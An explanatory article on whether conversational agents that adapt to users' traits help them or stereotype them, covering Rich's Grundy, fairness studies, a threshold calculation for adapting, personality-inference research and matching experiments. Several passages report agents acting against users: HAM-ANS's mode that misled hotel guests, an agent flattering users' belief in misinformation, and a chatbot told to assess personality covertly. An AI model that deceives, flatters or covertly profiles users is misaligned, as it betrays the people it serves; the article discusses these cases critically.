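# Conversational agents that adapt to users' traits: does adaptation help people or stereotype them?

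## What it means for a conversational agent to adapt to a user's traits

A conversational agent is a computer program that exchanges messages with a person in ordinary language, typed or spoken. ChatGPT is the best-known example, but voice assistants, automated tutors and the help windows on shopping sites are also conversational agents. Two people who ask one of these programs the same question may get different answers because the program uses information it has stored or inferred about each of them. Personalisation means any change in an agent's behaviour that depends on who the user is.

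A conversational agent adapts to a user's traits when it adjusts its responses to lasting characteristics of that person, rather than to a passing state such as a bad mood or an immediate task. A trait may be a habitual way of speaking, a level of education, membership of a social group or a feature of personality, which psychologists usually describe with the Big Five dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Adapting to traits might help an agent explain a mortgage better to a cautious first-time buyer, but it might also lead the agent to give that buyer the same answer it gives everyone with the same accent. Researchers disagree about how often each of these happens and how to tell them apart.

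### From cue to response

A conversational agent can adapt to a user's traits without being asked to. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What color is a football?" From the spelling "color", the agent infers that the user writes American English. It then chooses a dialogue strategy, meaning what to do next and how. It could answer for American football alone, describe both kinds of ball, or ask which game the user has in mind. If it answers for American football alone, it says "brown", whereas it would tell a user who typed "colour" that the ball is black and white.

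Jin and colleagues also give the idea an exact form. Write B for the user's background and Y for the agent's answer. Background has a causal effect on the answer if, for at least one pair of backgrounds,

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)),

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the background instead of merely observing it. The comparison is between whole distributions of answers, since a language model may reply differently each time. Jin and colleagues had no way to set the guess inside a large model, so they worked from outside. They rewrote each question in the style of another group, kept its meaning fixed, and compared the paired answers.

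The program can go wrong either in inferring a trait or in choosing a strategy for it. It may infer that a user is American from American spelling, when the user is in Leeds and never changed the spell-checker's settings. Or it may correctly infer that a user is American but choose the wrong strategy, as when that user coaches a girls' soccer team. A program can therefore detect traits accurately and still give poor answers, which better detection will not necessarily fix.

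### What the agent knows, and what it changes

If the football user had written "I'm American", nationality would be a stated trait, whereas the spelling only supports an inference. The distinction is not always clear. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, describes how ChatGPT's memory can store a user's name whether the user states it directly or mentions it in passing. The name is then a known fact, but any gender or ethnicity the model associates with it is still a guess. Implicit personalisation is adaptation that relies on cues the user did not offer for that purpose, such as a name or a dialect.

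Inferring personality from conversation is hard, so an agent that adapts to the traits it infers will often adapt to the wrong ones. In *HiCAP*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a dialogue model to classify speakers in Chinese television dramas as high or low on each Big Five trait. The model outperformed the nine other methods in the comparison and averaged 70.6% accuracy. Its accuracy was 85.4% for agreeableness but only 57.3% for openness, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on an evenly split sample.

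The same model adapts both the manner and the content of its replies. It uses a culture label to set a baseline of tone and politeness, then uses personality scores to adjust both the wording and what the reply talks about. In the football case, replying in American spelling would change the manner, while choosing which ball to describe changes the content. Users can at least notice a misjudged tone, but they have no way of noticing that an option was left out because the program misjudged a trait. In practice the two kinds of adaptation overlap, since simplifying an explanation for a supposed beginner usually leaves something out.

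### Who benefits

Adapting to a user's traits can benefit the user, the operator (the company or institution that runs the agent), or both. Users may get better learning, sounder advice or a hotel room that suits them, while operators may get higher sales and longer sessions. Sometimes the same adaptation benefits both, but nothing in the technique guarantees it.

Kobsa (1993), in *User Modeling*, describes an early example, HAM-ANS, a German dialogue system of the early 1980s that modelled what guests wanted from a hotel room. It also had a "non-cooperative" mode, which misled guests to steer their choice. The system could therefore use its user model, which is whatever a system stores or infers about one user and uses to choose its responses, to help guests or to mislead them. Kobsa advised people to treat such a system as the representative of a business, with the wariness they would show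 a salesman, and said they should be able to inspect what it had recorded about them.

Satisfaction is an awkward measure for this reason. Jin and colleagues discuss an agent that detects a user's belief in misinformation and gives answers sympathetic to it, which pleases the user but harms society. Similarly, an experiment that finds adapted messages more persuasive shows that adaptation benefits whoever wrote the messages, but not whether it benefits the reader.

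### How developers build adaptation

The oldest method is to write rules by hand. According to Kobsa, the developer identifies subgroups of users, picks signs that a program can use to recognise their members, and records what to assume about each subgroup. For example, a hospital database might classify a user as a doctor, a nurse or a statistician based on the technical terms in the query, and adjust its explanations to suit.

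Developers can also let a program learn a policy from rewards. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the ones that score well. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained this way. The agent reads a conversation one turn at a time, adds what it infers to a running profile, and asks the user a question when the profile lacks something the request depends on. A second model supplied the rewards by comparing each inferred preference with a known correct one. The training therefore rewards correct guesses about the user but does not directly reward good results in the user's life.

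The easiest way to adapt one of today's language models to a user is through the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The operator adds a short profile ("age: 45, education: Bachelor's") or passages that software has retrieved from earlier chats, and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a profile cut GPT-5.4-mini's score for recalling useful options from 86.5 to 46.9. Adding only retrieved history lowered it slightly, to 85.1, and adding both lowered it to 39.1.

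Finally, developers can train the model on preferences. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. The result fits an individual only if the pairs reflect that individual's choices. Zhang and colleagues point out that most such training has aimed at the preferences of a whole population. Their agent combines a learned policy with a stored profile, so the methods can be used together.

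### Grundy, the librarian program

Elaine Rich's program Grundy did much of this in the 1970s, using rules she wrote by hand. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, gave it the job of a public librarian helping a stranger find something to read over the weekend. A librarian would notice the stranger's age and sex, ask a question or two, and start suggesting novels. Grundy could not see its users, so it worked from what they typed.

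In *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) used "stereotype" as a technical term for a cluster of characteristics that often occur together in a group of users. Rich acknowledged the word's bad associations and asked readers to take it as purely descriptive. Each characteristic, called a facet, had a value (usually from −5 to 5) and a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. The SPORTS-PERSON stereotype, for instance, gave "thrill" a value of 5 with a rating of 700, and "romance" a value of −5 with a rating of 500. Events called triggers activated stereotypes. If a user reported not watching television, a trigger activated NON-TV-PERSON, which implied that the user was educated and serious. Its rating was only 800 because, as Rich noted, the person might be unable to afford a television.

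Several stereotypes were usually active at once, and they could conflict. On the numerical scales, the program averaged the predicted values, weighted by their ratings. The FEMINIST stereotype predicted a piety of −5 with a rating of 800. If another active stereotype had predicted +3 with a rating of 400, the combined value would have been about −2.3. The program also recorded the reasons for every entry so it could trace mistakes to their source.

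Rich prints a conversation with a user called John Greene. When he typed his name, "John" activated the MAN stereotype, which added a high tolerance for violence, a taste for suspense and fast plots, and a negative interest in romance to his user model. When the program prompted him to describe himself in a few words, his list included "jewish", "playful" and "eccentric". The program first suggested *Earth Angels*, a novel about a Catholic schoolgirl who becomes a nun and backs out just before her final vows. It chose the book based on an entry for liberal politics, which it had derived from "jewish".

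John did not want the book. Grundy asked him about its reasons for choosing it, roughly in order from least to most certain. It asked whether the problem was the character development, the romance or the politics, and he said no to each. Then it asked whether he was interested in the relationship of man to God, which it had also inferred from the word "jewish", and he said he was not. The program replaced the inference with his answer and suggested *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which he had already read and liked, and then *The Crying of Lot 49*, which he thought he might enjoy.

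The correction worked only on beliefs that had led to a suggestion. If John loved romances, the MAN stereotype would have kept most of them off the list, and he could not give feedback on the ones he never saw. Rich was aware of a related bias. Early inferences carry more weight than later ones because they shape the questions and observations that follow, and Grundy based its earliest inference about a new user on the user's first name.

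Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They judged 102 suggestions good and 39 bad (72% good) when it used its user model, and 54 good and 60 bad (47% good) when it picked books at random. Kobsa found hardly any other attempt in the 1980s to check whether user models were useful. Still, random selection is a weak baseline. A list of popular novels might have closed part of the gap, and so might recommendations based on the users' own words without any stereotype for their sex. The descriptions of the books also differed. With the user model on, Grundy chose which features of a book to mention so as to interest that reader, while it described the random suggestions using randomly chosen features. "Good" meant that the user liked the sound of the book, so some of the 25-point difference may be due to the descriptions.

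Grundy could also revise its stereotypes. Rich later wrote that she had based the original MAN stereotype only on her own intuitions about people and books. Each new piece of evidence moved a stored value slightly, because the old value kept a fixed and larger weight. Over the trial, the values for fast plots and suspense fell considerably, because the men who used the program were university teachers and graduate students who liked philosophical novels. The revised stereotype described Grundy's male users better as a group, but it still wasn't true of each of them. Grundy's stereotypes predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth fitted three separate stereotypes that predicted this interest, but he said he definitely did not have it.

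### Where personalisation becomes stereotyping

In ordinary use, stereotyping means treating a person as having the traits attributed to their group, without adequate evidence about that person. Most researchers could accept this definition and still disagree about whether Grundy stereotypes people, because they might differ on what evidence is adequate, or on whether evidence is the right criterion.

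In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) look instead at what the user wants. They argue that a chatbot should let a user's identity shape its recommendations only when the user wishes it to, should otherwise make neutral assumptions, and should always disclose any such influence. For example, if a student who mentions being Black asks which universities to consider, a list that includes historically Black colleges is a fair reading of the request. The same list is an uninvited guess if the student mentions only volunteering with an organisation that serves Black neighbourhoods. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, where their benchmark for speech models allows such adaptation only when the user explicitly requests it. They observe that one other benchmark rewards unrequested tailoring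 to a speaker's gender and another rewards mimicking the speaker's accent, both of which theirs penalises.

In their audit of chatbot recommendations by race, Kantharuban and colleagues themselves found that "neutral" answers, those given to requests without any identity cue, suited White users best. If an agent ignores identity unless asked to consider it, everyone else has to disclose more to get an equally fitting answer.

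In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) judge adaptation by its accuracy about the individual. They define stereotyping as applying a group's prototype to a person regardless of the evidence about that person, whatever the intent. Suppose five members of a group would rate the importance of religion at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A model that answers 6 for all of them matches the group average but is right about only one person. They argue that studies which compare only averages cannot detect this. Their test is attractive because it turns a moral dispute into something measurable. But it requires a record of what each person thinks, which an agent meeting a new user lacks. It also does not count a correct inference as a fault, even if the user would have preferred that nobody make it.

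Eloundou and colleagues focus on the harm that can result when ChatGPT knows a user's first name. They see an argument for ignoring names, which are unreliable evidence of demographic facts, and one for using them, since adapting to the likely facts might serve users better on average. They examine all kinds of differences between answers but consider two the most harmful: lower-quality answers for one group, and answers that perpetuate a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John, who asked the same question, to become a doctor. Other differences, such as restaurant recommendations that vary with the name, may not be harmful in either of these ways.

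This approach needs an account of harm, but people's reactions make a simple account difficult. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed participants image-search errors that reinforced, contradicted or were unrelated to gender stereotypes. The reinforcing errors felt more harmful, especially to women, but barely changed participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Some errors that contradicted stereotypes felt worse to men. Wang and colleagues conclude that harm cannot be the only guide to what developers should fix. Jin and colleagues would decide case by case, asking whether adaptation does more good and for whom, whether it breaks any law, and whether users know about it and have agreed to it.

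The rules give very different results for John Greene's session. He typed his name to start the program, and nothing suggests that he wanted it to count as evidence about his taste in fiction, so a rule based on his wishes forbids using the MAN stereotype. Under that rule, using "jewish" is more acceptable, because he offered the word when the program asked what sort of person he was. Under a rule based on accuracy, the novel about the nun counts against Grundy and the questions that followed count in its favor. Under a rule based on harm, one unwanted book matters little, but the same inference from the same name would matter much more if John had come for career advice.

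## Theory: when adapting to a trait should help and when it should misfire

When John Greene typed his first name, Grundy's MAN stereotype could improve his list of novels only if men and women wanted different books and John was fairly likely to share the taste that the program attributed to men. The same conditions apply to an agent that adjusts its tone to a user's extraversion. Two psychological theories suggest that people want different things from a conversation partner, and a simple calculation shows how reliable the guess about the individual has to be.

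### Similarity and accommodation

People tend to like those who resemble them. Psychologists call this similarity attraction, and Donn Byrne, who did much of the early work on it, reduced it to an equation. A colleague's recollection of Byrne, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives it as

Y = 5.44X + 6.62,

where X is the proportion of attitudes that two people share and Y is one person's attraction to the other on a scale from 2 to 14. The predicted score rises from 6.62 for a stranger who disagrees with the participant about everything to 12.06 for one who agrees about everything. In Byrne's usual experiment, though, the participant only read a questionnaire that the stranger had supposedly filled in. The two never met.

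*Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008) combined 460 results from 313 investigations. Actual similarity had a correlation of 0.47 with attraction. (A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation.) But the effect was significantly smaller once people had interacted at all, and it was no longer significant in existing relationships. Perceived similarity, which had a correlation of 0.39 overall, still predicted attraction there. Using an assistant every day is more like being in an existing relationship than judging a stranger from a questionnaire. If the human findings carry over, it matters more that the agent seems similar to the user than that it copies the user's personality test scores, and a benefit measured in a first session may fade.

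Psychologists also disagree about why similarity attracts. Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, used 240 laboratory studies to compare two explanations. Byrne's explanation is that people find agreement rewarding in itself. The other is that people use a shared attitude to infer what else a stranger is like. If the second explanation is right, an agent's matching personality should matter less to users as its answers give them better evidence of its quality.

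Howard Giles's communication accommodation theory describes how people adjust to each other in conversation. Speakers often converge, picking up the other person's accent, pace, vocabulary or gestures. The listener may take this as friendliness or as mockery. Because the theory covers the listener's interpretation as well as the speaker's behaviour, it does not predict that more convergence is always better. For example, if a bank's chatbot answered Glaswegian customers in Scots, some might be charmed and others might feel insulted.

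In this theory, over-accommodation means adjusting further than the listener needs or wants. The usual example is elderspeak, a patronising way of speaking to older adults. Younger adults who use it speak slowly and in short sentences, say "we" for "you", ask yes-or-no questions, and add endearments. It reflects the stereotype that old people understand less. Suppose a retired pharmacist mentions being 78 and asks whether two medicines interact. An agent that replies "Let's not worry about the long names, dear" has adapted to the user's age and given a worse answer than if it had ignored their age. Some older people do want slower speech, for instance because of poor hearing, but an agent can infer this more reliably from a request to repeat something than from the user's age.

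Human speakers can also correct themselves within a sentence or two when the listener frowns or answers sharply. An agent that adapts its manner to a stored profile does so before the user has reacted to anything.

### Why adaptation needs a crossover

Even if similarity attracts, it does not follow that an agent should match its users. Suppose equal numbers of extraverted and introverted users rate two versions of an agent from 1 to 10. These ratings are invented:

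| | Extraverted agent | Introverted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted users | 8 | 5 |
| Introverted users | 7 | 6 |

Matching, which means giving the agent the same personality as the user, produces an average rating of 7, and mismatching produces 6. Giving everyone the extraverted agent produces 7.5, and the operator doesn't need to know any user's personality to do it. Both groups prefer that agent, extraverts by 3 points and introverts by 1. An experimenter who compared only matched with mismatched pairs would conclude that matching works, without testing whether one agent for everyone works better.

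In a second invented table the preferences cross:

| | Extraverted agent | Introverted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted users | 9 | 3 |
| Introverted users | 4 | 8 |

Now the extraverted agent averages 6.5 if everyone gets it, the introverted agent averages 5.5, and perfect matching averages 8.5. This pattern, in which different kinds of users do better with different strategies, is called a crossover interaction. Without a crossover, the best single strategy does at least as well as any adapted one. The claim that some pupils learn best from pictures and others from text depends on the same pattern.

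A crossover may appear on one measure but not on another. Introverts might like a quiet tutor more but still learn more from a talkative one, so matching would improve their ratings of the tutor while lowering their marks. The figures in the table are also averages. Some introverts may prefer the extraverted agent, and matching would serve them worse even if the program identified every introvert correctly.

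### How often the guess must be right

In the second table, the extraverted agent is the sensible default, because it has the best average when the operator knows nothing about the user. If the program switches an introvert to the introverted agent, the rating rises from 4 to 8, a gain G of 4. If it switches an extravert by mistake, the rating falls from 9 to 3, a loss L of 6. Let p be the probability that the user is an introvert. The expected change from switching is

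pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 4 and L = 6, the threshold is 6/10, or 60%. A program that is right 55% of the time therefore makes its users worse off on average, even though it is more accurate than a coin toss.

How sure the program must be before adapting depends on what it changes. If a chattier greeting gains 4 points when it suits the user and loses 1 when it does not, the program only has to be more than 20% sure. If a right guess still gains 4 points but a wrong one loses 36 because it hides the option the user most needs, the program has to be more than 90% sure.

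The relevant probability is the program's accuracy among the users it switches, which can be far below its overall accuracy. Suppose only 20 of every 100 users are introverts, and the program classifies 70% of introverts and 70% of extraverts correctly. It labels 14 of the 20 introverts as introverted, but also 24 of the 80 extraverts. Only 14 of the 38 people it switches, or 37%, are introverts.

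Group labels run into trouble because groups overlap. Take two groups of equal size whose extraversion scores follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The spread is the same in both, and the averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average). Each group's average lies 0.2 standard deviations from the midpoint between them, so about 58% of members fall on the side that the label predicts. If the operator switches everyone in the less extraverted group to the introverted agent, the expected change for each of them is

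0.58 × 4 − 0.42 × 6 = −0.2.

The average rating across both groups drops from 6.5 to about 6.4, so the operator would do better to ignore the label even though it is informative. The groups would have to differ by slightly more than half a standard deviation for using the label to work as well as ignoring it.

This calculation assumes that someone just below the midpoint wants the introverted agent as much as an extreme introvert does. If preferences grow steadily stronger with distance from the midpoint, many of the wrong guesses affect people with only weak preferences, and adapting to the same label could help slightly on average. An experiment that sorts users into only two types cannot distinguish these cases.

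An agent can also ask the user. Suppose the user always answers honestly but finds the question annoying enough to take 1 point off the rating. Asking beats the default when 4p is greater than 1, so p must be above 25%. It beats switching on a guess when the expected loss from a mistake, 6(1 − p), is greater than 1, so p must be below about 83%. The agent should therefore ask when p is between those two values, and a group label that is right 58% of the time puts p well inside that range.

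### Combining a group average with evidence about the person

After a few exchanges, an agent has evidence about the individual as well as the group. Statisticians combine the two in a weighted average:

estimate = w × personal average + (1 − w) × group average,

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²).

Here n is the number of independent observations of the person, and the personal average is the mean of those observations. The variance (squared standard deviation) of the true values among group members is τ², and the variance of single observations around the person's own true value is σ².

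Each source's weight is proportional to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The personal average has a variance of σ²/n, so its precision is n/σ². The group average, used as a guess about one member, has a variance of τ², so its precision is 1/τ². The weight w is the personal average's precision divided by the sum of the two precisions.

Suppose an agent is estimating how much detail a user wants, from 0 to 10. The user's group averages 6, with τ² = 4 and σ² = 16, and the user's own messages average 2. After one message, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 5.2. After four, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 4, and after sixteen, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 2.8. Grundy's confidence ratings served a similar purpose, but Rich chose them by hand. In the formula, a varied group has a large τ², so its average carries less weight from the start.

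Single observations vary because people's behaviour depends on the day and the task as well as on their traits. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had six language models rate psychological problems such as anxiety and impulsiveness from about fifteen one-minute diary entries per person. The ratings correlated with people's own reports at an average of 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for one person's changes from day to day. A model that reads a single entry may therefore mistake a bad day for a neurotic disposition. Reading sixteen messages about the same bad day carries a similar risk, because they aren't independent observations.

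Stereotyping, as Zhong and colleagues define it, amounts to keeping w near zero however large n becomes. Five of the seven models they tested shifted their answers towards group averages when given a demographic profile. But even the correct weights leave some people worse off. Suppose an agent has no personal evidence about a user who belongs to one of the two overlapping groups above, and has to guess how extraverted they are. Using the group's average instead of the overall average lowers the agent's mean squared error for that group by about 4%. However, 46% of the group's members are closer to the overall average than to their own group's, so the agent's guess about each of them gets worse.

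The same thing happens on a smaller scale when the agent has personal evidence. In the example about detail, the personal average alone has a mean squared error of 4 after four messages. The weighted estimate halves this to 2 across the group. The error falls to 1 for a member who wants exactly the group's average amount of detail, but rises to 5 for the user whose true preference is 2. About 8% of members are far enough from the group's average that the weighted estimate is less accurate for them than their personal average.

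An operator who looks only at the mean error would see an improvement and miss the users who are served worse. Those users are also likely to be served worse repeatedly, because every service that relies on the same group average errs about them in the same direction, whereas chance errors in the personal average differ from one service to the next.

### How accurately programs infer personality

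When a program infers personality from text, researchers usually report the correlation, r, between the inferred scores and the user's answers to a personality questionnaire. To compare this with the threshold, suppose that both sets of scores are normally distributed and that the program sorts people into those above and those below the average. The proportion it sorts correctly is

½ + arcsin(r)/π,

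with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50% and a correlation of 1 gives 100%. To reach the 60% threshold in the example, r has to be about 0.31.

Programs that read ordinary text tend to fall just short of that. Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021) combined 23 independent estimates in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?* and found average correlations from 0.26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.30 for openness. *Digital data and personality* (2024) also covers sources such as videos and smartphones, and its 534 results from 42 studies give an overall correlation of 0.30. People judged others more accurately, with correlations from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness.

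Most of that work predates chatbots, which can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send fifteen messages to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They told the chatbot either only to be a helpful assistant, to get to know the user, or to assess the user's Big Five traits without the user noticing. GPT-4 then scored each user's traits from the transcripts. The average correlation between these scores and participants' self-reports was 0.117 for the helpful assistant, 0.218 for the chatbot told to get to know the user, and 0.443 for the covert assessor. Participants found the second and third chatbots equally natural and pleasant.

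GPT-4 did the scoring in every condition, so the difference came from what the conversations contained. An agent fixing someone's spreadsheet learns little about their personality. It could learn much more by steering the conversation towards the user, which would raise the accuracy above the example's threshold, but the user would have supplied the evidence without knowing what it was for.

Research on newer models has not settled the matter. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models, none specially trained for the task, on people's spontaneous streams of thought and video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings from people who know the person usually do. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind,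 and AI can tell*, the study had more than 160 participants and did not directly compare the models with the participants' friends and relatives. Diaries are also unusually rich material because speakers describe their own day and how they felt about it.

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, got much worse results from models they had not trained for the task. When GPT-5 mini scored interviews with 518 people, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.16. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini on interviews with known scores, the correlation for conscientiousness reached 0.718 in the better of two runs, but the correlation for openness was slightly negative in both.

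The high correlation may overstate how well the model distinguishes individuals. The interviews came from five earlier studies, which asked different questions and whose participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and college students. If these groups differ in average conscientiousness, part of the correlation could come from identifying an interview as a firefighter's and predicting the firefighters' average. Correlations within each group would separate this effect from accuracy about individuals. The estimate is also uncertain because Zhu and colleagues tested the model on a single held-out fifth of the sample, about a hundred people. However, their ten-question personality test was a noisy measure, which tends to make a model look less accurate than it is.

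The table converts these correlations into rates of correct classification, on the assumptions above.

| Evidence | Correlation | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues, helpful assistant | 0.117 | 53.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, untrained model, best trait | 0.158 | 55.1% |
| Peters and colleagues, getting acquainted | 0.218 | 57.0% |
| Moreno and colleagues, written language | 0.26 to 0.30 | 58.4% to 59.7% |
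| *Digital data and personality*, computer predictions | 0.30 | 59.7% |
| *Digital data and personality*, human judges | 0.38 to 0.57 | 62.4% to 69.3% |
| Peters and colleagues, covert assessment | 0.443 | 64.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, trained model, best trait | 0.718 | 75.5% |

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) provide the evidence closest to everyday use in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*. They collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort users into three levels on each trait. Its accuracy was above chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, so the topic mattered here too. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*,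 reports a best accuracy of 61% and notes that longer histories helped. That figure does not belong in the table, since random guessing among three equally common levels would be right only a third of the time. The model performed poorly on conscientiousness, the trait on which Zhu's trained model did best.

A program can also rank people better than chance and still estimate their traits less accurately than if it had guessed the average for everyone. Suppose its guesses and the true scores have the same average and a variance of 1. The mean squared error of the guesses is then 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the guesses and the true scores. Guessing the average for everyone has an error of 1, so the individual guesses are more accurate only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.3, their error is 1.4. The remedy is again to pull each guess towards the average. Here, reducing its distance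 from the average to 30% of the original cuts the error to 0.91.

In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), a language model predicted the Big Five scores of 46 people from profiles of their online behaviour. When it used a single interpretation of each profile, its predictions tended to correlate negatively with people's actual scores. The paper attributes this to the model imposing stereotypical personality profiles on ambiguous evidence. Combining several interpretations made the correlation positive for four of the five traits, with extraversion highest at 0.28. But both methods were off by an average of 0.945 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.836 when everyone was assigned the published population averages.

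A program that estimated its own uncertainty could adapt only in the clearest cases. With r = 0.3 and the ratings in the second table, a user has at least a 60% chance of being an introvert only if the program places them among the most introverted fifth. If the program switches only that fifth, about two-thirds of the switches are correct, and the average rating rises from 6.5 to about 6.6, compared with 8.5 for perfect matching. At the correlation of 0.117 that Peters and colleagues found for an ordinary assistant, fewer than 2% of users would meet the 60% threshold.

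## Experiments that match the agent's personality or way of speaking to the user's

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have tested for the crossover that matching needs, in which each type of user responds better to an agent with a similar personality. They first used computers that signalled a personality through a few cues, and later used chatbots. They usually compare matched pairs of users and agents with mismatched pairs, but this comparison can favour matching even without a crossover, as in the earlier example with invented ratings.

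### Nass's experiments, 1995 to 2001

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, argued that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) tested whether this includes liking those who resemble us. They had 48 people with dominant or submissive personalities each use a computer that behaved in a dominant or submissive way. According to the journal version of the paper, also from 1995, the pairing was random, with twelve people in each of the four combinations. Participants responded to the computers as they would to people with those personalities, and preferred computers whose personalities resembled their own.

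That is a crossover, but twelve people per combination is very few. An experiment with 24 matched and 24 mismatched participants has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. When small experiments do find an effect, their estimates of its size also tend to be too large.

Nass and Lee (2001), in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, repeated the test with a synthetic voice. Extraverted and introverted participants (72 in total, according to BBC News) visited a book-buying website and heard either an extraverted or an introverted voice. They recognised the voice's personality, although it was plainly a machine's. When it matched their own, they rated the voice, the book reviews and the reviewer more highly. This should worry anyone who hopes that matching helps users, because a voice's resemblance to the listener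 is no evidence that a book is good.

Nass also co-authored an experiment with a contrary result. In this 2000 study, summarised in *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026), he and Katherine Isbister varied the personality of an on-screen character. Users liked a character whose cues were consistent, but they tended to prefer one whose personality complemented their own. This preference is also a crossover, so adaptation could have helped these users, but matching would generally have given them the character they liked less.

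### When most users prefer the same chatbot

Ahmad, Siemon and Robra-Bissantz (2021), in *Communicating with Machines*, found no significant benefit from similarity between a chatbot's personality and the user's. They showed 263 people two videos, each about three minutes long, of a chatbot called Raffi talking with a person about everyday things such as books and travel. Raffi was extraverted in one video, with short informal sentences, compliments and many topics, and introverted in the other, with longer sentences, a richer vocabulary and only a couple of topics. Participants imagined themselves as the human in the chat and rated how satisfying the communication was from 1 to 7.

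| Participants | Number | Extraverted chatbot | Introverted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 58 | 5.40 | 5.30 |
| Middle group | 114 | 5.03 | 4.84 |
| Extraverts | 91 | 5.42 | 5.20 |

All three groups rated the extraverted chatbot higher on average. The difference was not significant within any group, but it was barely significant across all participants (5.25 against 5.08). In the videos, the extraverted version of the chatbot, Raffi, talked to an extravert and the introverted version talked to an introvert, so viewers may have been rating the pair rather than the chatbot alone.

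Ahmad and colleagues noticed that some introverts strongly preferred the extraverted chatbot and some extraverts the introverted one. They concluded that chatbots should adapt to the user's personality. Their data support adapting to individual preferences, but suggest that a person's extraversion is a poor guide to those preferences.

Fernau, Hillmann and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Personality-Aware Chatbots* that people rated a chatbot higher when its personality type matched their own. The researchers recruited 300 crowd workers, of whom 266 gave usable data. Each person talked to two chatbots about what job might suit them, one with the participant's own personality type and one with the opposite type. On five-point scales, the matched chatbot scored higher for satisfaction (3.94 against 3.58), naturalness (3.68 against 3.45), trustworthiness (3.52 against 3.38), appropriateness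 (3.74 against 3.24) and whether participants would recommend it to friends (3.56 against 3.20). All five differences were significant, though Fernau and colleagues describe the effect as small.

They also report how the introverted chatbot, Sophia, compared with the extraverted one, Carla. Sophia averaged 3.94 for appropriateness and Carla 3.04. Since 165 of the participants were introverts and 101 were extraverts, these averages are enough to work out what each group preferred. Let a be the introverts' average preference for Sophia over Carla, and b the extraverts' average preference for Sophia over Carla. For introverts Sophia was the match, and for extraverts she was the mismatch, so

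(165a − 101b) / 266 = 3.74 − 3.24 = 0.50,

(165a + 101b) / 266 = 3.94 − 3.04 = 0.90.

The solution is a = 1.13 for introverts and b = 0.53 for extraverts, so both groups found Sophia more appropriate, introverts by a wider margin. The same calculation for trustworthiness, where Sophia averaged 3.68 and Carla 3.22, gives preferences for Sophia of 0.48 among introverts and 0.42 among extraverts.

Neither appropriateness nor trustworthiness showed a crossover, in which each group would rate its matching chatbot higher. Giving everyone Sophia would have produced averages of 3.94 for appropriateness and 3.68 for trustworthiness, whereas perfect matching produced 3.74 and 3.52. Matched chatbots scored higher on trust mostly because introverts outnumbered extraverts, so Sophia made up 62% of the matched chatbots but only 38% of the mismatched ones. If both groups had trusted Sophia more by the same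 amount, this imbalance alone would have given the matched chatbots a lead of 0.11, compared with the 0.14 that Fernau and colleagues observed. They do not break down overall satisfaction in the same way, so it could still show a crossover, but they say that the more formal chatbot did better on that measure too.

People of both types might understandably want Sophia's help with a job search. Carla's extraversion was largely informality, and her most emotional version used 25 positive and 26 neutral emojis in 287 words.

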